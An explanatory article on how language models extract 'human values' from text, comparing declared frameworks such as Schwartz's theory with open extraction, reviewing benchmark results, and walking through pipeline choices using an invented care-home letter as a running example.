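# Whose values a language model reports as "human values" when no moral framework is specified

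## What it means to find "human values" in a text

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a text and name the human values in it. Social scientists use them this way on political writing, and AI companies use them on conversations with their products. The instructions may include a list of values with definitions. If they don't, the model uses its own notion of what human values are. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is concerned with where that notion comes from, whose views it resembles and how far anyone should rely on it.

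Here is a made-up example of a text that someone might give to a model:

> A son keeps his mother at home, whatever he has to give up. My brother says a care home would be safer, and that I should think of my own children.

A reader could defensibly say that the writer values "filial duty", "care", "tradition" or "responsibility", but these labels describe rather different men. If care moves him, he wants his mother to be well, and proof that the home is safer ought to change his mind. Such proof is mostly irrelevant if he is moved by filial duty, because he owes her this either way. A reader who chooses "tradition" would assume that he keeps up his family's customs in general, and might go on to guess at his religion or his vote. "Responsibility" gives his brother's argument more force, because he is responsible for his children too.

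A social scientist who labels thousands of such texts will draw conclusions about whole groups of people from the words the model uses. An AI developer wants to know which motives its assistant supports when a man like this asks for advice. If a ministry holds a public consultation on elderly care, a summary that reads "people value care" suggests better-staffed care homes, while "people value family duty" suggests payments for relatives who give up work.

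People also disagree about what adults owe their parents. A map in the Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe* shows that 93% of adults in Georgia agree that grown-up sons and daughters have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, against 16% in the Netherlands. A Twitter user made the map with data from the World Values Survey and the related European Values Study. The World Values Survey has asked about people's beliefs and values since 1981, in over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. *The moral assumption of care for parents* (Aristegui Fradua, Beloki Marañón and Silvestre Cabrera, 2023) compared answers to the same item in Norway, Germany, Russia, Italy and Spain, and found that they were more closely related to the country's type of welfare state than to the respondent's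 sex.

People within a single country also disagree. In 2017 and 2018, interviewers asked 1,528 people in Germany a similar question about an ill parent. About 48% agreed that care was the children's duty and 36% disagreed, according to the counts in *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in IHSN's catalogue of survey data. A model that learned about human values mostly from Dutch writing might well name the man's motive differently from one that learned about them from Georgian writing, though the survey figures alone cannot show that.

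### Values, and who holds them

Broadly, a value is something a person or group treats as worth pursuing or protecting, such as honesty, safety or family duty. Psychologists often use a narrower definition. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group. Schwartz (2022) uses the fact that values hold across situations to distinguish them from norms, which usually concern particular actions. By that test, the man's first sentence states a norm (sons keep their mothers at home), and the value is whatever motivates it. He never names that value, so any label for it involves some inference.

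Other researchers use looser definitions. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, counts as a value any normative consideration (a thought about what is good or what ought to happen) that appears to influence a chatbot's reply. The study adds that scholars do not agree on what values are.

An author *expresses* a value by holding it or appealing to it. A reader or a model *attributes* a value by saying that it is in the text. Someone *endorses* a value by judging it to be right. The man may express duty while a model attributes tradition to him, and a Dutch reader may endorse neither. The man also reports his brother's concern for safety, which a careless labeller would attribute to the man himself.

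Huang and colleagues try to attribute to a chatbot's users only the values that the users state outright. Suppose someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion mentions prices and says the reunion should strengthen family bonds. "Family bonds" would count as a value, but "economic inclusivity", which a reader might guess from the mention of prices, would not. This rule reduces guessing, though the model still has to choose the words for each value.

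### Declared frameworks and open extraction

A declared framework is a list of values with definitions, which researchers fix before anyone reads the texts and then give to the model. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, a contest for programs that label values, used a framework of nineteen values. Each value came with a definition and often a note on how to distinguish it from similar values. People had annotated about 3,000 texts with these values, sentence by sentence. They also marked whether each sentence described the value as attained or constrained, so "the home is safer" would be marked as attaining personal security and "the home is dangerous" as constraining it.

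In open extraction, the model names the values in its own words, without a list to choose from. For example, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o name in one to four words the core value behind each option in a Reddit dilemma. Whatever notion of human values the model applies in such a case is its default standard.

The nineteen values in the Touché contest come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is probably the framework readers will meet most often in this work. His original 1992 version has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz argues that they are likely to be universal because they answer needs that people have everywhere, namely to meet their bodily needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups alive. He arranges the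 values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. They compare the circle to the continuum of colours and quote Schwartz's early remark that the theory's way of dividing it is "arbitrary".

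The list has no entry for filial duty. The nearest place is probably interpersonal conformity, where Schwartz and colleagues put an older questionnaire item about honouring one's parents and where Touché lists respect for elders. The other labels find homes more easily. The matching in this table is one reasonable reading, and an annotator could argue with it:

| Label for the man's motive | Nearest of the nineteen Schwartz values | What that value covers | Part of the circle |
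|---|---|---|---|
| Filial duty | Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting or harming others | Conservation |
| Tradition | Tradition | Keeping up cultural, family or religious traditions | Conservation |
| Care | Benevolence–caring | Devotion to the welfare of one's own group | Self-transcendence |
| Responsibility | Benevolence–dependability | Being a reliable member of one's own group | Self-transcendence |

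So the choice between four near-synonyms determines which part of the circle the man is placed in. Over a thousand similar letters, it could determine whether the public looks attached to custom or devoted to other people. Programs that use the list also often leave out the circle. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) looks for the nineteen values in political texts and treats each one as a separate yes-or-no label.

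Moral Foundations Theory starts from moral intuitions, whereas Schwartz's theory starts from goals. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain why moralities differ so much between cultures yet share themes. The first version had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution). "WEIRD" stands for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most of psychology's research subjects.

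Applying this theory changes the reading of the care-home text. Atari and colleagues define care as intuitions about avoiding physical and emotional damage to another person, which fits the brother's worry about safety at least as well as it fits the writer. Their authority foundation includes defending traditions, and loyalty covers cooperation within one's own group. Both brothers may therefore be motivated by care, and the writer also by loyalty or authority. An annotator using Schwartz's framework could describe the same quarrel as a conflict between tradition and personal security. Researchers dispute how well either framework applies across cultures, but both have published definitions that a reader can use to judge whether a given label is wrong.

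### Why the default answer cannot fail on its own terms

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose and contested idea people have in mind when they use a word like "values". Researchers turn this into a systematized concept, an explicit definition. From that definition they build an instrument, such as a questionnaire or a prompt, and use it to take measurements. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go from the background concept to the instrument with little or no definition in between.

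In open extraction, a prompt asks a model for the human values in a text without saying what human values are or what it takes for a text to express one. Suppose a model is given the care-home text and answers "tradition". That answer could be wrong only relative to some account of those two things, and the only account available is the model's default standard, which also produced the answer. "The model found the human values here" then means no more than "the model found what it classifies as human values here", which would be just as true if it had answered "care".

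A model may return "tradition" on one run and "care" on the next for the same text. This shows that the instrument is unstable, but not which answer was wrong. Consistent answers don't help much either. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) cites recent work in measurement theory that counts a model's labels as measurement only if someone can show that they track the intended concept and not the model's prior assumptions. No one can show this if the concept hasn't been stated.

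Touché's declared definitions restrict "benevolence: caring" to concern for people close to the author, such as family and friends, and place concern for people in general under "universalism: concern". If a model labels a politician's speech about the nation's elderly "benevolence: caring", anyone with the definitions can show that the label is wrong. The everyday word "caring" has no such limit, so the same label would pass under open extraction.

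A model given a definition may not use it. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) reports earlier work by Halterman and Keith, who found that when a researcher's definition departs from what a model learned in training, the labels can end up measuring the model's background concept instead. Even a correct label doesn't show that the model used the definition, because, as *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out, the label may come from associations with its name or from worked examples in the prompt. The model's default standard can therefore affect its labels even when researchers declare a framework. With a declared framework, however, researchers can detect this by testing cases where the written definition and the ordinary meaning of the word would give different labels.

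People can also check a label against an outside standard after open extraction, by asking the writer whether he accepts it or by having other readers label the text without seeing the model's answer. Each check replaces the original claim with a narrower one that can be false, such as "the model found what the writer would say" or "the model found what these twelve readers found".

### Three questions inside "whose values?"

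"Whose values did the model find?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One question is whose values the text expresses. It has to be answered separately for the man and his brother, and they are the best sources. Another question is whose concepts are used to classify those values. They could be Schwartz's, or those of whoever wrote the model's training text and shaped its later behaviour. The evidence for this comes from comparing the model's labels with those of different groups of people. Huang and colleagues raise a form of this concern about their own study, which used Claude models to read conversations with Claude. They say that a model whose training stressed helpfulness may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour.

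The remaining question is whose values an AI should act on, which an accurate reading of the text can't settle. Even if an assistant described the man's values accurately, in words he would accept, its developers would still have to decide whether it should help him keep his mother at home, press his brother's point about safety or put the children first. His mother presumably has a view too, but the text leaves it out. Value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to infer what people value so that it can act on those values, raises all three questions at once.

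### Four measures of agreement

Researchers who check a model's labels against people's labels usually report precision, recall and the F1 score. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that are right. If it gives ten labels and eight are right, precision is 0.8. *Recall* is the share of the right labels that the model found. If there were sixteen to find and it found those eight, recall is 0.5. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.62 in this example. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot score well by attaching every value to every sentence.

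The best entry in the 2024 Touché contest had an average F1 of 0.39 for detecting the nineteen values, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. It scored 0.46 on tradition, 0.34 on benevolence: caring and only 0.24 on interpersonal conformity. The values central to the care-home text were therefore hard for programs of that time to detect, even with definitions available.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 80 texts out of 100 and chance alone would give 50, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. In Chen and colleagues' study, two authors sorted 458 extracted values into four broad groups and agreed on 423 of them, for a kappa of 0.896.

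Precision, recall and F1 can only be calculated against a set of correct labels, and under open extraction people have to create that set first. Kappa is easier to obtain because it needs only two labellers, but two labellers who both mistake the man's duty for tradition will agree perfectly.

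## Choosing between a declared list of values and the model's own

Before a model reads any texts, a researcher has to decide how much to tell it about values. The most demanding option is a full framework with definitions, such as the nineteen Schwartz values in Touché's 2024 contest. Touché also has rules for close cases. A sentence that mentions budgets or costs counts as "power: resources" only if the money is an essential part of the argument. A writer's own health comes under "security: personal", and the health of a whole group under "security: societal". Such rules let a critic prove a label wrong, but they take a long time to write, and the researcher can't label any value the list leaves out.

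An easier option is to give the model the names of the values without definitions. This keeps the names consistent, but the model still supplies their meanings from its default standard. For example, two teams might both report how much "benevolence" they found in letters about elderly care, even though one team's model counted only devotion to relatives and the other's counted kindness to anyone.

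The other options leave more of the work to a model. It can draft the framework from a theory's published papers, which experts then correct. It can propose values from a sample of the texts, and researchers can then freeze the list and apply it to all of them, as Anthropic did with 339 values. Or it can name values freely in every text without a list, which can reveal values that nobody thought to look for. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (2024) combined a test for values chosen in advance with a search for others, and the search found values that the researchers had not expected. Freezing a discovered list keeps some of this benefit and makes texts comparable, but the entries still come from the model's default standard.

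### Value Lens and its successor

*Value Lens* (De la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts the framework from papers on a theory of values (two articles by Schwartz, in the test). The model writes an entry for each value, with a description, related words and examples, and an expert then corrects and expands the entries. A second model uses the entries to list the values that a text states or implies. A third model rates how the text treats each of these values, from strong support through neutral to strong resistance, and must justify each rating from the text. It can also answer "reframing" if the text accepts a value but changes its meaning.

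The rating step would matter for the care-home text because detection alone might list tradition and personal security together, even though the writer mentions safety only to report an argument he rejects.

*Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (de la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) presents the successor, which keeps the three steps but makes the expert's review optional. In the paper's worked example, someone no longer wants to climb the corporate ladder because fulfilment matters more than titles or pay. The system identifies achievement, rated as mildly resisted, and self-direction, rated as strongly supported.

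The published entry for achievement shows why the expert's review is worth keeping. Its related words include "status", "prestige" and "leadership", whereas Touché puts the pursuit of social status under power and reserves achievement for performance. A detector that follows the entry will therefore label some sentences "achievement" that Touché's annotators would have labelled "power", even though both are meant to follow Schwartz's theory.

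De la Cruz and colleagues tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 7,600 annotated texts from ValueEval, the dataset behind Touché's contest. They report micro F1, which pools all the label decisions, so that common values count for most. The last column of this table divides recall by precision, which gives the number of labels the model produced for each label the annotators had given:

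| Model | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Model labels per annotator label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.275 | 0.448 | 0.341 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.248 | 0.481 | 0.328 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.347 | 0.302 | 0.323 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 | 0.391 | 0.275 | 0.322 | 0.7 |

De la Cruz and colleagues conclude from the similar F1 scores that the design of the system matters more than the choice of model. This is hard to judge because they did not test the system with parts removed, and a plain prompt might have done as well. Despite the similar scores, Llama 4 Scout found nearly three times as many values as Qwen3 in the same texts, so a ministry's summary of its consultation would depend heavily on which model it used. People have not yet checked the ratings of support and resistance.

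The 2025 paper compares Value Lens's micro F1 of 0.328 with 0.390 for the best fine-tuned system, meaning one trained further on the contest's labelled sentences. But Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), who describe the winning system in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, report their 0.39 as a macro F1, which averages the scores of the individual values so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Value Lens's macro F1 was 0.301, so the gap is wider than in the 2025 paper's comparison.

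Even 0.301 probably overstates its performance. The 7,600 texts came from the contest's validation set. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) count 14,904 sentences in that set, of which exactly 7,600 express at least one value. The test therefore seems to have left out the sentences that express no value, for which any label would have been wrong.

Scores varied widely between individual values. Value Lens scored higher than the contest winner on six of the nineteen, including tradition (0.54 against 0.46), though the two were tested on different sentences. It scored only 0.14 on interpersonal conformity and 0.10 on personal security, where the winner scored 0.42. On letters like the care-home text, it would often detect the writer's attachment to tradition but miss his brother's worry about safety.

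### People disagree under the same definitions

Some of the models' apparent mistakes come from the labels they are scored against. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes how 66 annotators, in a separate team for each of nine languages, applied the nineteen values under shared guidelines. Before curators reviewed the labels, agreement was 0.486 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, and ranged from 0.340 to 0.680 depending on the language. In the finished data, 30% of the English and French sentences are labeled with a value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. The texts may account for some of that difference, but Legkas and colleagues also attribute it to annotation style and warn that similar sentences in different languages may have received different labels. Their system has a separate component for each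 language, so it probably learned some of each team's habits, which a model given only the definitions can't do.

The curators also kept only the dominant values in each sentence. If a model found both tradition and benevolence in the care-home text and the curators had kept only tradition, the model's answer of benevolence would count as an error, even if it was defensible.

Social media posts produce similar disagreement. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts for Schwartz values, and their agreement was low. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not every disability is visible thought it expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. But they were split over humility, because some read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others. An off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with people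 even less than they agreed with one another.

A model can still be close to the average opinion. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared individual ratings with the consensus on 4,503 of the same posts, each with at least four raters. A language model's rating was typically off by 1.45, and a human rater's by 1.74. Which of the two results matters depends on whether the researcher wants to know how a typical reader sees a post or how a particular reader does.

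Of the Schwartz detectors discussed here, the one in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) agrees most with human annotators, with a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples. It first finds the values in a text and then marks whether the text endorses, discourages or merely discusses each one. Two people deciding which values were present reached a kappa of 0.75 with each other. A declared framework therefore lets researchers measure how much readers disagree and find the definitions responsible, although it does not make readers agree.

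### How much description helps

A declared list of values needs definitions as well as names. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of the ten original Schwartz values without definitions and asked for the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Twenty models chose the reference label 68% of the time on average, and the best, Gemma 4 26B, did so 86% of the time.

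This was a much easier test than ValueEval. Each text had one correct label out of ten, and the set included only texts on whose value two other models had agreed, which removed many of the doubtful cases. Even so, both human annotators, who had a guide with definitions, independently chose the reference label for only 611 of the texts. Value names without definitions appear to work when a text expresses one value clearly. The experiment had no condition with definitions, so we can't tell how much definitions would have helped.

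*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* directly tested whether fuller descriptions help. Its prompts for large language models already had a one-line definition of each of the nineteen values. The researchers also wrote 58 short passages of definitions, advice for annotators and contrasts between similar values, and added the two passages closest in meaning to each sentence. Macro F1 rose by between 0.013 and 0.030 for every model, whether the model was given one sentence or the whole document. Most of the gain disappeared when Gemma 3 was given two random passages instead. Prompted models therefore seem to benefit from descriptions that are relevant to the decision. For the care-home text, a relevant description would be one that contrasts caring for relatives with keeping up a custom, rather than a paragraph on hedonism.

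Long prompts can also reduce accuracy. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used ValueEval's 2023 collection of arguments and its 20 value categories. With all 20 definitions in one prompt, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.52, and the researchers noticed that models given such prompts tended to pick values from the beginning and end of the list. EAVIT instead runs a smaller model, trained on labelled arguments, five times on each text. It accepts the values this model identifies most consistently, drops those it rarely identifies, and sends the uncertain ones, about three per text, to GPT-4o with their definitions. This raised the F1 to 0.69. The smaller model alone scored 0.57, so much of EAVIT's performance came from training on the annotators' labels, and GPT-4o's check of the uncertain values added the rest.

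Theory may add nothing if it doesn't help distinguish one label from another. Yeste and Rosso added an explanation of Schwartz's circle to a prompt that already defined the nineteen values. Macro F1 fell from 0.243 to 0.240, while the average number of labels per sentence rose from about 1.1 to 1.5.

Trained classifiers still lead on the Touché data. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, a small trained model with the whole document and the added passages reached a macro F1 of 0.314, against 0.241 for the best prompted model. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso reached about 0.34 by averaging three trained models. Neither result matches the 0.39 that a 2024 system reached, though that system read the texts in their original languages and these read English translations. The prompted models in all these ValueEval tests are well behind the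 best models of late 2026, which may do better. But if annotators agree only moderately, even a much stronger model will keep losing points when its labels differ from the annotators' habits.

### The case against declared lists

A declared list of values may be based on people who don't resemble those whose texts a model will process. According to Epstein and colleagues, Schwartz identified the original ten values with a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers answered in 20 countries. The sample covered many countries but few kinds of people, and most of them had more schooling than their neighbours.

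Schwartz's defenders can cite many later surveys. Yeste and Rosso report broad support for the circle across cultures, and links between people's values and their behaviour. Schwartz claims only that people in different societies recognise the same basic values and that the same pairs of values tend to be compatible or in conflict. People can still rank those values very differently.

Some samples, including some from sub-Saharan Africa, did not show the expected structure. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, blamed the questionnaire, which asked people to rate abstract words. They instead asked respondents how similar they were to imaginary people described in short portraits, and found roughly the predicted structure in South Africa, Italy and Uganda. This defence is reasonable, but the theory would be hard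 to refute if its failures could always be blamed on the questionnaire.

These surveys measure how people answer questions about themselves, and the values people express in writing may not be arranged in the same way. The evidence from text is mixed. In Chetvergov and colleagues' experiment, the models chose a neighbouring value on the circle in 51% of their errors, about twice as often as their general label preferences would predict. But when Yeste and Rosso trained a classifier to avoid errors far from the correct value on the circle, the true order of the values helped no more than a random order.

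Moral Foundations Theory has held up less well across populations. *The Moral Foundations Hypothesis Does Not Replicate Well in Black Samples* (Davis et al., 2016) reports that the link between political conservatism and the foundations of loyalty, authority and purity was weaker among Black Americans than among white Americans. *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries* (Iurino and Saucier, 2020) reports that people's answers did not fit the five foundations well. The theory's supporters responded by revising it. Atari and colleagues split the fairness foundation in two and wrote a new questionnaire, and Haidt has proposed liberty as a further foundation. Revising the theory in response to evidence is to its credit, but a researcher who declares "Moral Foundations Theory" has to say which version.

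A deeper objection is that a list can miss values its authors' culture doesn't emphasise. *Chinese Values and the Search for Culture-Free Dimensions of Culture* (Chinese Culture Connection, 1987) reports a survey of students in 22 countries, with 40 items based on the values Chinese scholars had named as fundamental. Three of the four dimensions it found resembled those from an earlier survey with Western origins. The fourth, which included persistence and thrift, had no counterpart there. The items also included filial piety, described as obedience, respect and financial support for one's parents. Ubuntu, the southern African idea that people become persons through their relations with others, would probably have to be divided between benevolence, universalism and conformity.

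Schwartz replies that he tested for gaps. Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought his survey lacked, and people's ratings of these correlated with the existing values as he had predicted, without revealing a new basic one. This is good evidence that the circle has no large gap, but weaker evidence that its labels will suit a particular set of texts. Filial duty may well belong in the conformity region statistically, but summarizing the care-home writer's view as "avoidance of upsetting or harming other people" leaves out what he said about sons and mothers.

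Schwartz's theory allows a researcher to fill a gap in the list. He and his colleagues regard the division of the circle as a matter of convenience, so a researcher can mark off a narrower segment, call it "filial duty" and define it. A model's default standard also has gaps, but they are harder to find and fill because there is no published list to check.

### Choosing by purpose

Researchers should generally declare a framework and define its values whenever someone will compare the results or act on them, but leave the list of values open while they are still finding out what the texts contain.

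Comparing groups of texts needs the most preparation. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, annotators found stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, 4.8 percentage points more often in party manifestos than in news. Gemma 2 9B, a small model prompted with labelled examples, found it 3.2 points more often in news. The error could be detected only because people had labelled the same sentences. Yeste and Rosso suggest annotating about 20 documents from each group to correct such estimates.

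Value names without definitions are adequate for roughly sorting short texts that each make one clear point. A framework drafted by a model from theory papers can save weeks of writing if an expert checks it against the rules the annotators will follow, especially for neighbouring values. If the texts come from people the theory's surveys barely reached, some of those people should revise the list before the model uses it. An assistant advising one man about his mother hardly needs a list, because it can ask him whether "duty" is the right word.

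The ministry consulting on elderly care has reason to use both methods. It could first let a model name values freely in a few hundred letters, where staff might notice that duty to parents keeps coming up. They would then add "filial duty" to the Schwartz list, write down how it differs from tradition and from caring, and have people label a sample from each region. After that, the model would go through all the letters using the fixed list.

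## Extracting values without a list, step by step

A ministry that lets a model freely name the values it finds in a few hundred letters still has many choices to make. Someone selects the passages, writes a prompt that produces short value names and decides what evidence the model must give. Software or staff then merge names that mean the same thing, sort the rest into clusters and give each cluster a heading, and someone reviews the result. The model's default standard can affect each of these steps, and the finished list usually won't show where it did.

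The care-home text is an illustration throughout. Its labels and counts are made up, but the prompts and other figures come from published studies.

### Selecting passages

Much of what people write expresses no value worth recording, so researchers usually filter it first. Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations between people and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in February 2025. A Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, from questions with a verifiable answer (the capital of France) to questions that depend entirely on personal preference (whether to become a vegetarian). The researchers kept the two most subjective levels, a total of 308,210 conversations, or 44%. People checked 90 of the ratings and agreed with the decision to keep or drop the conversation about 98% of the time.

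A filter like this depends on what the model treats as a matter of fact. "A son keeps his mother at home" is phrased as a fact, while the brother's advice contains an obvious "should". A filter that worked sentence by sentence could therefore discard the first, which is the writer's own conviction, and keep the brother's advice. People may be especially likely to state a value as fact when everyone around them shares it, in which case the filter would tend to lose whatever a community takes for granted. Researchers can check for this by having people read a random sample of the discarded passages. Filtering whole letters instead of sentences also helps.

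### Prompting for short names

Huang and colleagues told Claude to give each value an accurate name of one to four words, or to write "none" if it found no values. Short labels are easy to count, but they leave out a person's reasons. The limit allows "filial duty" or "care" but not "keeping one's mother at home no matter what."

The rest of the prompt set how much Claude could infer. It could count a user's values only if the user stated them, but for the chatbot it could also count values implied by how a reply framed the choices or redirected a request. Under these rules, Claude found no user values in 55% of conversations and no chatbot values in 1.4%.

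The same difference appears within a single conversation. In one public example, a user asks a chatbot to shorten the titles of listings for artificial vegetables and desserts. With the main prompt, Claude found that the chatbot had shown helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. With a variant limited to values the chatbot had stated, it answered "none". Running two prompts on the same sample of texts is an easy way to see how much of a result comes from the instructions.

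A prompt can also ask for a moral judgement. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether models keep the same position when they get opposing questions about controversies described on Wikipedia. To identify the values involved, the paper uses GPT-4.1 to name up to five values that an agreeing answer would demonstrate. The prompt asks for values that are "morally good or practically helpful" as well as bad or unhelpful ones, with "negative sounding phrasing" for the latter.

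GPT-4.1 then has to decide which values are bad before it can name them, and it has only its own standard to go by. For one pair of questions about sweatshops, the values on the side that defends them include "utilitarianism" and "labor devaluation". Someone who defends sweatshops as a source of jobs might accept "utilitarianism" but would be unlikely to describe their aim as devaluing labour. With the same instructions, a model could label the care-home writer's motive "filial duty" or "neglect of one's children", depending on which brother it favors.

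The prompt also prescribes some names, such as "hedonism" for "prioritizing entertainment over wellbeing". In Schwartz's framework, hedonism is an ordinary value that anyone may hold. A researcher who matched the two sets of results by name would be comparing a criticism with a neutral description.

These names may have affected a later finding. Gupta and colleagues had a model check which of the extracted values appeared in other models' answers. The answers leaned towards values such as "prioritizing accountability" and away from "evading accountability" and "marginalization". Even a model trained only to predict text leaned this way, although it almost always argued whichever side it was asked to argue. A model that argues both sides should show both sets of values about equally. The lean may have arisen because the checking model was less likely to identify a value in an answer when the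 value's name was an accusation. Researchers could test this by removing the moral instructions, extracting the values again and seeing whether the lean shrinks.

### Allowing only one value

Chen and colleagues started from 5,728 Reddit dilemmas that earlier researchers had already reduced to two options, each with costs and benefits. They had GPT-4o "identify the single most dominant core value that this choice seeks to uphold" for each option. Two authors then reviewed 800 of these labels, drawn from 400 posts. Both accepted the label in 92% of cases, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.833.

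In this acceptance check, the two authors saw GPT-4o's label and its reasoning, then said whether the label was acceptable. They might have accepted either "filial duty" or "care" for the man who keeps his mother at home, so the 92% measures how often they found a label defensible, not how often they would have chosen it themselves.

The one-value rule might reduce the care-home text to "filial duty" against "safety". This leaves out the brother's point about the children and the writer's willingness to make sacrifices. Both men may also want their mother to be well, but with one label each they appear to have nothing in common. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single option can involve several values.

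The rule also affects their main result. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the options, and all three favoured "Exploration & Growth" over "Benevolence & Connection". Suppose one option is a job abroad that would also pay for a mother's care. If GPT-4o labels that option "growth" and staying at home "connection", a model that picks the job for the mother's sake still counts as preferring growth. Asking for every value behind an option, and a ranking of them, would show how often one value dominates.

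### Asking for evidence

Both of these studies had the model write a few sentences of reasoning before its labels. This helps a reviewer follow the answer, but a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any label. It is stricter to require the exact words that support each value and the name of the person who holds it. A program can then confirm that the words are in the text. For the care-home text, the output might look like this:

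| Value | Supporting words | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Filial duty | "A son keeps his mother at home" | The writer |
| Self-sacrifice | "whatever he has to give up" | The writer |
| Safety | "a care home would be safer" | The brother, as the writer reports him |
| Responsibility to children | "think of my own children" | The brother, as the writer reports him |

A label can be wrong even when the quotation supporting it is genuine. A model that read the first sentence as an expression of love could quote the same words to support "care". To catch such errors, researchers can show people the quotation without the label and ask what value they see in it.

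The last column is often the hardest to fill in. Huang and colleagues discuss a chatbot that writes a prayer at a user's request. Their definition allows "religious devotion" to count among the chatbot's values because it guided the text, but they doubt that the chatbot can be said to hold it. They also found that Claude often recorded "strong support" for a user's values when the chatbot had only written persuasive text because the user asked for it.

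### Merging synonyms

Letting a model name values freely produces many labels. Huang and colleagues collected 3,307 distinct values for the chatbot and 2,483 for its users, Chen and colleagues 2,288, and Gupta and colleagues over 34,000 from 22,950 questions. Many of these differ only in wording. "Filial duty" and "duty to parents" can probably share a label in most research, but "caring for parents" should stay separate if researchers want to know whether proof that the care home is safer would change the writer's mind.

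In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged overlapping labels by keeping the more frequent of the two, on the grounds that people mention important values more often. Merging labels and removing duplicates reduced 1,183 distinct values to 123.

In a public consultation, however, frequency also depends on who wrote the most letters. Suppose the model finds "family care" in 140 letters and "filial duty" in 12, mostly from one immigrant community, and the software treats the two as overlapping. "Family care" then replaces "filial duty" in all 12 letters because that community is small. A log of every merger, with counts for each region or language, would let the ministry notice this.

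Rare labels can also disappear without being merged with others. To protect users' privacy, Huang and colleagues removed any value that Claude had found in only one or a few conversations. "Filial piety" appeared often enough to be kept, but other values specific to small groups may not have.

### Clustering

Even after merging, a list of thousands of values is too long to read, so researchers usually shorten it by grouping similar labels. An embedding model turns each label into a series of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the labels into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each label to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats.

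Huang and colleagues applied this several times to build a hierarchy, and Chen and colleagues borrowed the method. The researchers choose the number of levels, *L*, and the number of groups at the top. Each level then shrinks by the same ratio:

(number at this level) ÷ (number at the level below) = (number at the top ÷ number at the bottom)^(1/(*L* − 1))

Chen and colleagues started with 2,288 values and wanted four levels, with four groups at the top. The ratio between successive levels is therefore (4/2,288)^(1/3), or about 0.12, which gives roughly 276, 33 and 4 groups. After they merged clusters with similar names, they had 175, 33 and 4. Huang and colleagues sorted 3,307 values into 266 groups, then 26, then 5: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal values.

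In both studies, the researchers set the number of groups in advance, so neither study shows that values come in four or five basic kinds. Chen and colleagues point out that their four groups resemble the four regions of Schwartz's circle, and they treat this as support for their framework. The support is rather weak, because they had asked for four groups, and GPT-4o, which named them, was very probably trained on text describing Schwartz's theory.

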